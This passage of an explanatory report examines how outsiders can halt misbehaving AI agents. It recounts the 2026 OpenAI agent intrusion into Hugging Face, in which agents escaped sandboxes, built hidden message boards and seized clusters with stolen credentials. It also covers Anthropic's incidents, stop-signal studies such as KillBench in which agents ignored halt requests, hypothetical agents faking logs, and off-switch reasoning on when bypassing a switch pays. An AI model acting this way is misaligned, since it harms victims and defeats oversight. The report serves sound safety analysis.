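An outside party needs to know which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it before it can send an authenticated command. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes ways to provide this information. *Identity binding* authenticates a person or company and links that identity to a particular running agent or to its actions. *Certification* gives assurance about an agent's behavior and properties. An *agent ID* holds this kind of information about one running agent.

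Identity binding can keep the identity private, much as a passer-by can report a car's number plate without learning the owner's name. If an agent flooded a hotel's booking system with false reservations, the hotel could report the agent's ID to the provider, which could halt that agent alone. Without an ID, the provider might have to search through thousands of customers, or the hotel might have to block them all.

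An ID also has to be hard to copy, or a misbehaving agent could present someone else's and get an innocent agent halted. Signatures help, because an agent's program can sign its requests with a key that others don't have. But a signature shows only that a request came from the holder of the key, not that the agent is behaving well. An intruder who steals the key can sign as the agent, just as the man in Austin allegedly used a colleague's account.

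Most of this helps a website check an agent, but a stop command is sent to the agent, which has to check the sender. The agent's program would need an address where it accepts commands and a list of the parties whose signatures it trusts. A hospital or a hotel can't realistically be on every agent's list. It would be more practical to list a few providers or public bodies, which would authenticate the victim, look at the evidence and send the command. California does something similar for robotaxis, where officials must arrange access with the manufacturer before they send it any orders. Which bodies should have that power over AI agents is a legal question, and the technology works much the same whoever holds it.

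It is harder to set the scope of a stop command when an agent runs as several copies. A command addressed to one copy's own ID leaves the rest running. An ID shared by all the copies lets one command halt them together, but a mistaken command then does more damage. Giving each copy both its own ID and one for the operator's whole deployment would let the sender choose whether to stop a single copy or the whole deployment.

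No common channel seems to exist through which an outsider could send a verified stop command to agents from different companies. Companies have so far deployed only parts of such a system. Fewer than a quarter of the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed in early 2026 published a stable identifier. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent goes further than most by signing its web requests, so a site can confirm where they came from. Operators can also buy authenticated stop controls for their own agents, such as one from Salesforce's MuleSoft.

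Even if agent IDs were widely adopted, the people most likely to cause trouble could avoid them most easily, because an operator who runs a downloaded model can leave the ID out. Websites could refuse agents that have no ID, but they would first have to tell those agents from human visitors.

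## Finding the agent and cutting off what it needs

Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems in July 2026, a week before either company knew whose agents they were. Both companies later published detailed timelines, which are probably the best public record of an outside party trying to stop AI agents.

### What OpenAI noticed before the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and weren't supposed to have open access to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI both operated the agents and provided their models, so nobody was better placed to stop them.

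Signs of trouble appeared well before the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The agents had built the message board inside a shared service for downloading software. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

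Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the download service down. Responders who investigated the next day found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. The leaders handling the incident didn't yet understand what the board was or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC, agents were back on the internet, and by the next afternoon they had a new message board.

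The 27 June decision is fairly easy to understand. Agents in a hacking test are bound to set off security alarms, and an alarm that staff can trace to such a test seems to have an innocent explanation. Resuming on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then the company had evidence of a serious compromise. The 5 July containment only shut the agents out of one service. It did not stop OpenAI from starting more agents, and these found another route, much as Perez warned that a program might if it were cut off from one tool.

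### What Hugging Face stopped and what it couldn't reach

The agents were looking for the answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. They got into its systems early on Saturday 11 July. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands on a server there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked the credentials they had taken. The company also improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

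Hugging Face's later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first was on 9 July, while the agents were still preparing, and the last was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That averages nearly three actions a minute over four and a half days.

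Hugging Face's containment almost certainly ended the intrusion. OpenAI didn't begin stopping the test runs until 19 July, six days after the last recorded action, and it credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Some runs may have finished by themselves in the meantime, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intervened before 19 July.

Containment protected Hugging Face but didn't stop the agents. Hugging Face had no access to the model, the program around it, the message board or OpenAI's computers. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own research systems and eventually gained administrator control of a cluster there.

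Hugging Face did get one step closer to the source. The agents had run much of their campaign from an outside sandbox that they had broken into, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up. Hugging Face says it recovered some of the agents' logs from this machine during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". The machine's owner had no part in OpenAI's test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that even at the end of July the public account described the owner only as an unknown third party. Tracing an intrusion back one step may therefore lead to another victim. Modal could presumably have closed the sandbox without knowing who was behind the agents, but the agents would have lost only a base of operations and could have looked for another.

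Other clues were misleading. The agents had used login credentials that ordinary Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, so some of the activity appeared to come from those users. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose wouldn't have helped much, since an agent using someone else's account is unlikely to present its own ID. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face said it didn't know which model was responsible, and suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a downloaded one with no restrictions. In fact, the developer was running its own models in a test.

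### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion, but as a customer. It wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. This alert, which was unrelated to Hugging Face, led OpenAI to its agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents took control of a host machine and then of the cluster. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to notice them.

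On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. By comparing these details, the companies realised, nine days after the intrusion began, that they were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the information needed to find the agents. If Hugging Face had sent a list of stolen credentials and suspicious server names to the large AI companies on 13 July, OpenAI might have recognised its server and stopped the agents before they took over the cluster. Credentials are safe to share once they no longer work. Sending such a list takes little effort for a victim who can't find an agent, but it helps only if the operator reads the list and is willing to act.

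Stopping the models completely took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version. It had missed that version even though it had built the models, owned the computers and badly wanted the models stopped.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access. Because a later agent can use what an earlier one left behind, a responder who halts an agent should also find and revoke any credentials it has collected.

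### Pausing unless someone finds a false alarm

Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The company aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

Under this rule, if the 12:03 alert on 19 July had paged someone at once and counted as severe, the pause would have come by about 12:33, more than three hours before the agents took control of the host machine. At the rate Hugging Face recorded, agents would still have taken about 80 actions in those 30 minutes.

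It is less clear whether the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders had quickly found an explanation for that alert, and someone who traces an alarm to an approved test may well call it false. The rule works better if an alarm counts as false only when the agent was allowed to do what it did, not whenever staff know which run triggered it.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate in hindsight. It had also tuned its monitors on the kinds of behaviour found in this incident, so they might do worse on the next one.

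Pausing by default suits an internal test, because a needless pause wastes little more than some researchers' time. It would be much more disruptive for customers' agents, because even a good monitor produces many false alarms. Axios reports that OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" in severe cases, which would take people out of the final decision, much as automatic flight termination did for rockets.

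The rule gives outsiders no role, so Hugging Face couldn't have invoked it even if it had known whom to call. A provider could similarly promise to pause any agent that a victim reports, unless the provider can show within 30 minutes that the report is wrong. It would need to authenticate the victim first.

### Anthropic's later discoveries

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own security tests. It found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. Anthropic began disclosing the incidents on 30 July, probably about three months after the earliest one. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth, which it discussed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

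Lieu's office notes that OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet through an unknown weakness, while Anthropic's had a connection that a vendor had left open by mistake. Closing that connection would probably have been enough to contain Claude, but OpenAI had to close one route after another.

On 9 October Anthropic reported more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some of them on US government websites. In July one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

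Anthropic took much longer to notice the false tip than Hugging Face took to notice its intruders, probably mostly because the incidents differed so much in size. Thousands of commands on a company's servers leave plenty for a monitor to find, but one false tip looks like any other crank message, and this one was marked as spam. A victim's own monitoring is therefore most useful against large intrusions that leave many traces. The tip also took only a moment to send, so even a perfectly reliable way to stop the model wouldn't have prevented it unless someone had noticed what the model was about to do.

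### From detection to the power grid

Hugging Face relied on its own defences and, a week later, on a cooperative operator. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what the US government could do if the operator couldn't or wouldn't help. It ranks the options in six steps, from most to least precise, and gives a reason why each might fail.

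| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer or the business using the model | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnecting the agent or revoking its credentials | The developer or cloud company | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control |
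| 4. Shutting down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Forcing a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points and companies that lease out data-centre space | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
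| 6. Disconnecting the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The OpenAI incident ended at the third step. Detection failed for weeks, and revoking credentials on 5 July worked only briefly, but shutting down the models worked once OpenAI knew they were responsible. The lower steps are for cases where nobody who controls the model is able or willing to switch it off, which luckily did not happen here.

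Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't intervene because its licence gives it no control over the adapted model or the hardware.

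The case for cutting the power is strongest in this middle range. A less dangerous agent wouldn't justify blacking out a building, and in a national emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Officials also have to be able to find where the agent is running. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the places that could host an agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the giant training sites.

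The ladder's steps can fail together, which limits their value as backups for one another. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could defeat several at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by compromising the computers that would carry it out. If false logs convinced everyone that nothing was wrong, nobody would use any of the six steps.

### Why cutting the grid connection may not be enough

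Data centres are built to survive a power cut. When the grid fails, batteries usually keep the servers running until generators start, and the generators can run as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and continued on backup power.

The US government already counts on this. During a heatwave in early July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning, as Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reported. The ability that helped the grid that week would also help a misbehaving agent outlast a disconnection. With 24 hours of fuel, a data centre would have kept the agents running for almost twice the 13 hours they needed to spread through Hugging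 Face's systems. (The 24 hours is an assumption; sites differ.)

Backup generators and batteries can keep a data centre's servers running after it is cut off from the grid, so somebody would have to switch those off too, normally from inside the building. But staff who cooperate can shut down the particular servers, which is quicker and spares the other customers, so there is hardly any need to cut the electricity. If the staff refuse, cutting it may achieve nothing for a day or more. Grid disconnection is therefore useful mainly where the backup power is missing or has already failed.

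Legal action is no faster. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that US electricity law doesn't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, especially one whose activity harms people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if companies don't act voluntarily, and call the grid "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise current policy proposals for settling who should decide to stop a system but not how anyone would do it. Even with a law such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Hugging Face incident prompted, someone would still need a way to turn off the generators.

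Their report covers only US authority over sites that run American companies' most advanced models. It leaves out international cooperation and controls built into the models themselves. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly restart somewhere else, which it acknowledges isn't true of every agent. Most of these limits strengthen its conclusion, since an agent that ran in a foreign data centre or copied itself quickly would be harder to stop than the one it describes. Leaving out built-in controls weakens it, because a well-designed model might never need such drastic measures.

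### Copies and downloadable models

An agent that relies on a hosted model can copy itself in seconds, because it only has to move its program, notes and credentials. All the copies still call the same model provider, which can halt them together if it can recognise them. An agent that takes the model with it has to move a much larger file and find expensive processors to run it, but then no model provider can cut it off.

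The agents at Hugging Face seem to have been the easier kind to stop, because their model stayed on OpenAI's computers. They worked from many short-lived sandboxes and moved their communication channels around, which made them hard to remove from outside, but shutting down the model stopped every agent that depended on it.

Responders have to find every copy of the agent. If they have a 95 percent chance of finding each of 20 copies, and the chances are independent, they find all 20 only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). They also have to halt copies faster than the agent makes new ones. If they halt half of the remaining copies every day and each survivor then makes one new copy, the total doesn't fall from one day to the next. Cleaning up copies on thousands of strangers' machines would be like removing a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, except that the agent might notice and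 adapt.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the file for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal it and the developer can't recall it. When an operator runs such a model on its own hardware, the third step of the ladder isn't available. An outside party would have to find the hardware, cut off its connections or contain the agent on each victim's systems.

Hugging Face's investigation shows why people value this independence. The company first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. The same independence that would make a misbehaving open-weight agent hard to stop let a victim respond within hours. A ban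 on open-weight models would have slowed the defenders in this case and would not have affected the agents, which ran on OpenAI's own models.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If that is right, leverage over a few providers will cover a smaller share of dangerous agents. National borders will further limit that leverage. Schneier asked his readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model, and thought it "would be an international crisis". Hugging Face got a full account from OpenAI, which operated the intruding agents, largely because OpenAI was willing to give one.

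### Chips that need a licence to run

If nobody can control the model, it might still be possible to control the processors it runs on. In 2024 James Petrie proposed *offline licensing*, in which an AI chip stops working unless it has a licence from a regulator. Each licence covers a set amount of computing, and the chip's owner must get another when it runs out. Petrie intended this mainly for enforcing export controls and preventing unregulated training of dangerous models. He suggested that a firmware update could add a basic version to some existing chips.

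As a way to stop an agent, a licence has one major advantage over every step of the ladder. The chip halts when no new licence arrives, so the regulator doesn't have to get a signal to it, and hiding the chip or disconnecting it from the internet wouldn't keep it running. A drone that lands when it loses its pilot's signal works the same way.

The drawback is that a chip keeps running until its licence expires. If each licence lasts about 30 days, a regulator that decides not to renew one waits 15 days on average for the chip to halt, while the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted less than three days. One-day licences would cut the average wait to 12 hours, but then a day's failure at the licensing office would halt every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals.

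The regulator would also have to know which chips the agent was using, because refusing licences to everyone would shut down a large part of the world's AI. The scheme wouldn't cover chips already in use unless their owners installed the update. Licensing is therefore better suited to a long-running agent on known hardware than to an emergency, and it couldn't have stopped the July agents in time.

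### Stopping an agent that is everywhere

Colgan and colleagues' ladder extends only as far as a single building. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer studied three possible responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue one. He concluded that none could be relied on to work.

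Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the agent. It would keep copies from reaching new victims or each other, but a copy whose model runs on the same machine would keep working there. Without the network, responders would also lose most ways of finding the copies and sending them a stop command. The shutdown's damage to hospitals, banks and power companies could easily exceed the harm the agent was doing, so governments would have good reason to hesitate and might act too late.

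*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". A tested procedure for shutting down data centres is worth funding in advance if control can still be regained. If it can't, the money is better spent on making essential systems harder to break into, and Gruetzemacher argues that this investment has to start immediately.

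## Whether an agent obeys a stop signal it reads

An agent that works on a website has to read its pages, so the website's owner can address the agent by putting a message on one of them, even if the agent carries no identifier and the owner doesn't know who runs it. For example, a university might tell an agent to stop copying its staff directory this way, without controlling any part of the agent.

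Such a message works only if it reaches the model (*delivery*) and the agent then halts (*compliance*).

### Getting the message to the model

Text on a web page, such as a stop signal, fails to reach an agent more often than the site's owner might expect. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) served test pages to the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and checked what reached the answers. None of the tools used text that a page adds by running a script. OpenAI's tool rejected four of eight file formats after downloading them, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a long page.

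All three tools also keep pages they have fetched and reuse them for other customers. After Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's tool began giving updated answers about 30 minutes later, while the other two kept giving outdated answers for a day or more. If the university posted its message at noon, an agent using one of these tools might still be reading a copy saved that morning.

An agent that operates a web browser loads the live page, so it probably avoids most of these problems. But it may never visit the page that carries the message.

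### KillBench

Lee and Park (2025), in *AI Kill Switch for malicious web-based LLM agent*, proposed that website owners use such messages to halt malicious agents. A February 2026 version, *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, reported that the best message succeeded more than 80% of the time. A later revision, which added Kim as an author, introduced a harder test called KillBench, and the average success rate fell to 47%. Part of the drop probably comes from a stricter measure, since the earlier score seems to have counted refusals the agents would have made anyway.

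KillBench consists of 550 prompts that ask an agent to do something harmful on a copy or imitation of a real website. They cover eight scenarios, including harassment, misinformation, cybercrime and collecting personal data. The researchers built agents in four configurations:

- an ordinary browsing agent
- one that also sees images of the page
- one prepared to disregard stop signals
- one whose model lacks the usual safety training

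They tried four kinds of signal on each: a text that an automated search had found effective, a human-written instruction, a legal warning, and a computer-optimised string of characters. Another 250 harmless tasks served as a control.

Many models refuse harmful tasks without any signal, and a signal shouldn't get credit for that. KillBench therefore uses a conditional halt rate:

conditional halt rate = trials halted at once by the signal ÷ trials in which the agent had not already refused by itself

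In one set of 50 cybercrime tasks, for example, the handwritten instruction halted an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in only 20, or 40%. But the agent had already refused the other 30, so the instruction halted it in every task it had not refused, a conditional halt rate of 100%.

| Signal | Mean conditional halt rate, harmful tasks | Success rate, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
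| Text found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten instruction | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The top two signals are effectively tied. They differ by 0.8 points, and the researchers ran each test only once, so a repeat could easily reverse their order. The best single result was 98.1%, for the searched text against an agent that could see images and ran on xAI's Grok 4.3, so a message on a page can sometimes halt almost every agent that reads it.

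The mean halt rate across all the signals varied widely by model, from 8.9% for the least responsive to 46.2% for GPT-5.2. It varied much less by scenario, from 26% to 35%.

Agents that had been prepared to disregard stop signals halted less often. The searched text halted about 57% of ordinary agents but only 16% of prepared ones, and the handwritten instruction's success rate fell from 63% to 8%. The model without safety training almost never halted for the legal warning, but the searched text and the handwritten instruction still halted it more than a third of the time. The warning seems to depend on the model having learned to respect the law, while the other two also rely on its general tendency to follow instructions.

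### The cost to legitimate agents

The signals also halted agents that were doing nothing wrong. Without a signal, an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of the harmless tasks. The searched text, the least disruptive of the effective signals, cut this to 22.0%, and the handwritten instruction and the legal warning cut it to about 1%. The optimised string interrupted fewer harmless tasks, but it halted hardly any agents.

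Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop's website, all running on GPT-5.2, and ten of them are harmful. If they behaved as the agents in KillBench did, the searched text would halt about five of the harmful ones, and the other 990 would complete about 560 fewer tasks. Few shops would accept that, except perhaps during an attack.

Lee and Park suggest limiting the damage by posting the signal only where harm is concentrated, such as on account settings, payment pages and tools for exporting data in bulk. This should work fairly well for export tools, which few visitors need, but it works badly for payment pages, which every legitimate shopping agent has to visit. The owner needs a signal that halts an agent only if its task is harmful, and none of the four does this reliably.

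### Why the halt rates are upper bounds

KillBench measures compliance alone. The researchers made sure that the agent received the signal, so the halt rates don't include any failures of delivery. In practice:

share of agents halted = share that receive the signal × share of those that halt

If the signal reaches half of the agents and 47% of those halt, about 24% halt overall (0.5 × 0.47). But delivery and compliance may be linked. If operators who prepare agents to disregard signals also give them browsers that filter pages heavily, the agents that receive the signal will be more compliant than average. The overall share would then be above 24%, but no higher than 47%.

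An agent may do harm before it halts. KillBench records whether the agent stopped, but not whether it had copied some of the staff directory first. Its results cover only web agents, so they may not apply to agents that write code or control robots. Only one model was tested on the harmless tasks, and none of the models tested was among the leading ones of December 2026.

### Later tests on ordinary agents

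Nobody seems to have repeated KillBench, but three other studies from 2026 tested whether agents with harmless tasks comply with rules or stop requests.

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether six agents obey standing prohibitions. The agents were asked to scrape (automatically copy) the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid it in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors should leave alone. When plainly instructed to scrape, five of the agents almost never complied with the prohibition, and the sixth, Grok, complied 11% of the time. Human volunteers held back from scraping 49% of the prohibited sites, but also 39% of the sites that allowed it.

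Reading the rules didn't help much. When the user's prompt included links to them, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but complied only 14% of the time. In about 70% of the cases where agents gave a reason for going ahead, they had found no objection in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. This looks more like poor reading than defiance. Claude and Gemini complied about 86% of the time when the prompt contained the full rules and a strong legal warning, but a website's owner doesn't control the user's prompt.

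A direct request to stop works better at the start of a task than in the middle. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents run a routine check on a server that displayed a notice asking automated visitors to leave. Two models withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o withdrew in 15, and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 11. A fifth model mostly failed to engage with the server.

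In separate tests, the request to halt arrived after the agent had run one or two commands. Two OpenAI models did not stop in any of 40 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20. In half of the OpenAI trials, the request was at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it appeared in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but finished the job anyway. A model can therefore receive a stop request, and even acknowledge it, without complying.

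Munirathinam then changed the program around the model so that it ended the loop as soon as it found the halt request. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 28 of 120 (23%) when the model decided whether to stop. That is unsurprising, because the program was built to do this. But only the operator can install such a program, so a website's owner can't rely on it.

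Newer models obey their own operators much more reliably. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of seven models working on programming tasks, and let each model check the request's digital signature. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7%. Some models carried on even after confirming the signature, often because they put the task first or had nearly finished it. One received a warning that its budget was running out, with an order to stop, and treated it as a reason to hurry.

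An outside party usually can't provide a signature that the agent trusts. Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without signatures. Separately, they hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. A model should ignore these hidden requests, since anyone could have written them.

| Model | Failed to obey a direct stop request without a signature | Halted by a hidden stop request |
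|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Models that readily obeyed direct requests also tended to obey hidden ones, although DeepSeek did fairly well on both. With the signature check, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 23.0% to zero on the same tasks, so its earlier failures probably came more from doubt about the sender than from unwillingness to stop.

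This is bad news for stopping agents through web pages. A message from a website's owner looks to the model much like one of the hidden requests, so a developer who trains models to resist malicious text will probably make them ignore the owner too. Fable 5's single halt in 32 suggests that this has already happened to some extent. However, the hidden requests used only one wording, and the agents were doing legitimate work. An agent with a harmful task might respond more readily to a message that leads it to recognise the harm, which is partly how KillBench's searched text works.

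### From cooperative to uncooperative agents

The three later studies mostly tested agents that nobody had told to ignore rules or stop requests. An operator who wants an agent to keep going can choose the model and prepare the agent, so the average halt rate is a poor guide to what a victim would face. The 8.9% for KillBench's least responsive model, or the 8% and 16% for prepared agents, is more realistic. Even a successful halt may be brief, because the operator can restart the agent.

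An agent can also be uncooperative without a hostile operator. Biyani and colleagues cite other experiments in which some models tampered with their shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. Biyani and colleagues' own test would miss this resistance because it records only how a model responds after a request arrives.

The evidence is more useful for an agent that has made a mistake, such as misreading its instructions and copying the wrong directory. Such an agent may well stop, because nobody has prepared it to ignore the university's message. However, many of the agents in these tests also had no reason to resist, and they kept working.

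An outside party therefore learns more when a stop signal fails than when it works. If a cooperative agent ignores the signal, an uncooperative one probably will too, but a signal that halts every cooperative agent may still fail to stop an uncooperative one. The university can reasonably post its message, since this does little harm on a page that few legitimate agents need, but it should also block access to the directory.

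## Designing agents that stay interruptible

An agent is *interruptible* if people can stop it without it resisting or learning to avoid being stopped. The agent's developer can try to build in this property, but the owner of a website the agent visits can't. Since about 2015, theorists have worked on agents that would have no reason to interfere with their off switch. Engineers have more often built controls that work whatever the agent is trying to do.

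### Why an agent might resist a stop

An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal will rate a shutdown badly, because it can't reach the goal once it has stopped. It can therefore resist shutdown without having anything like a survival instinct. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley notes that words such as "wants" can simply describe how an agent behaves, and readers can interpret such words the same way in the rest of this literature.

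An agent won't necessarily resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that some of them, such as respecting what people want, can count against staying switched on. The conclusion that it would resist a stop even in a catastrophe depends on assuming that it gives human welfare very little weight. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues' mathematical argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown. It argues that knowing what most possible goals would favour doesn't help much in predicting what a particular agent will do. These objections are fair, but a developer who can't inspect an agent's goals can't rule out resistance, so it makes sense to design for it.

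### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the person. It aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows whether U is positive or negative. The robot can:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U
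- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off

A person who judges perfectly allows the action only when U is positive. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, the three choices are worth:

acting = E[U], switching off = 0, deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

Deferring is never worse than the other two, because the person filters out the bad cases and keeps the good ones.

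An agent might propose merging two customer databases. It estimates a 90 percent chance that the merger is worth +10 to the owner and a 10 percent chance that the merger scrambles the records and is worth −20.

- acting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- deferring: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The agent gains 2 by leaving the switch alone. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, though, she sometimes blocks a good merger and sometimes allows a bad one:

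deferring = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.1 × (−20) × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This is better than 7 only when *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. If the owner errs more often than that, the agent does better, by its own estimate, to bypass the switch.

The threshold also depends on how sure the agent is. If it put the chance of scrambled records at 1 percent, it would have reason to defer only to an owner who was wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. An agent that is certain it knows U has reason to defer only to someone who never errs. Sometimes this is sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly certain would reason the same way.

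When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

σ² × (how steeply the person's approval rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

Uncertainty therefore helps keep an agent interruptible, and so does a person whose decisions closely track the value of the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that has to estimate a person's wishes from signals. If the person makes mistakes, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't just make an agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then have trouble finding anything useful to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot became less valuable once it was more uncertain than the evidence justified, and its value fell faster when it had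 more actions to choose from.

The game is less encouraging for outside parties, because it assumes that the person at the switch is also the person whose interests the robot serves. If a ticket seller orders an agent to stop buying up concert tickets for its operator, the order is good evidence that the purchases are bad for the seller, but little evidence about whether they are bad for the operator. An agent built on this model would have a reason to obey the seller only if the order also gave it information about the operator's interests, for example that the purchases were illegal.

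Outside parties also tend to know less about what an agent is doing, so they make more mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an agent can have new reasons to disable its switch when it and the person have different information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their own model also leaves out agents that can learn about U, the value of an action to the person, in some other way. Such an agent may do best to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

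### Learning to avoid the button

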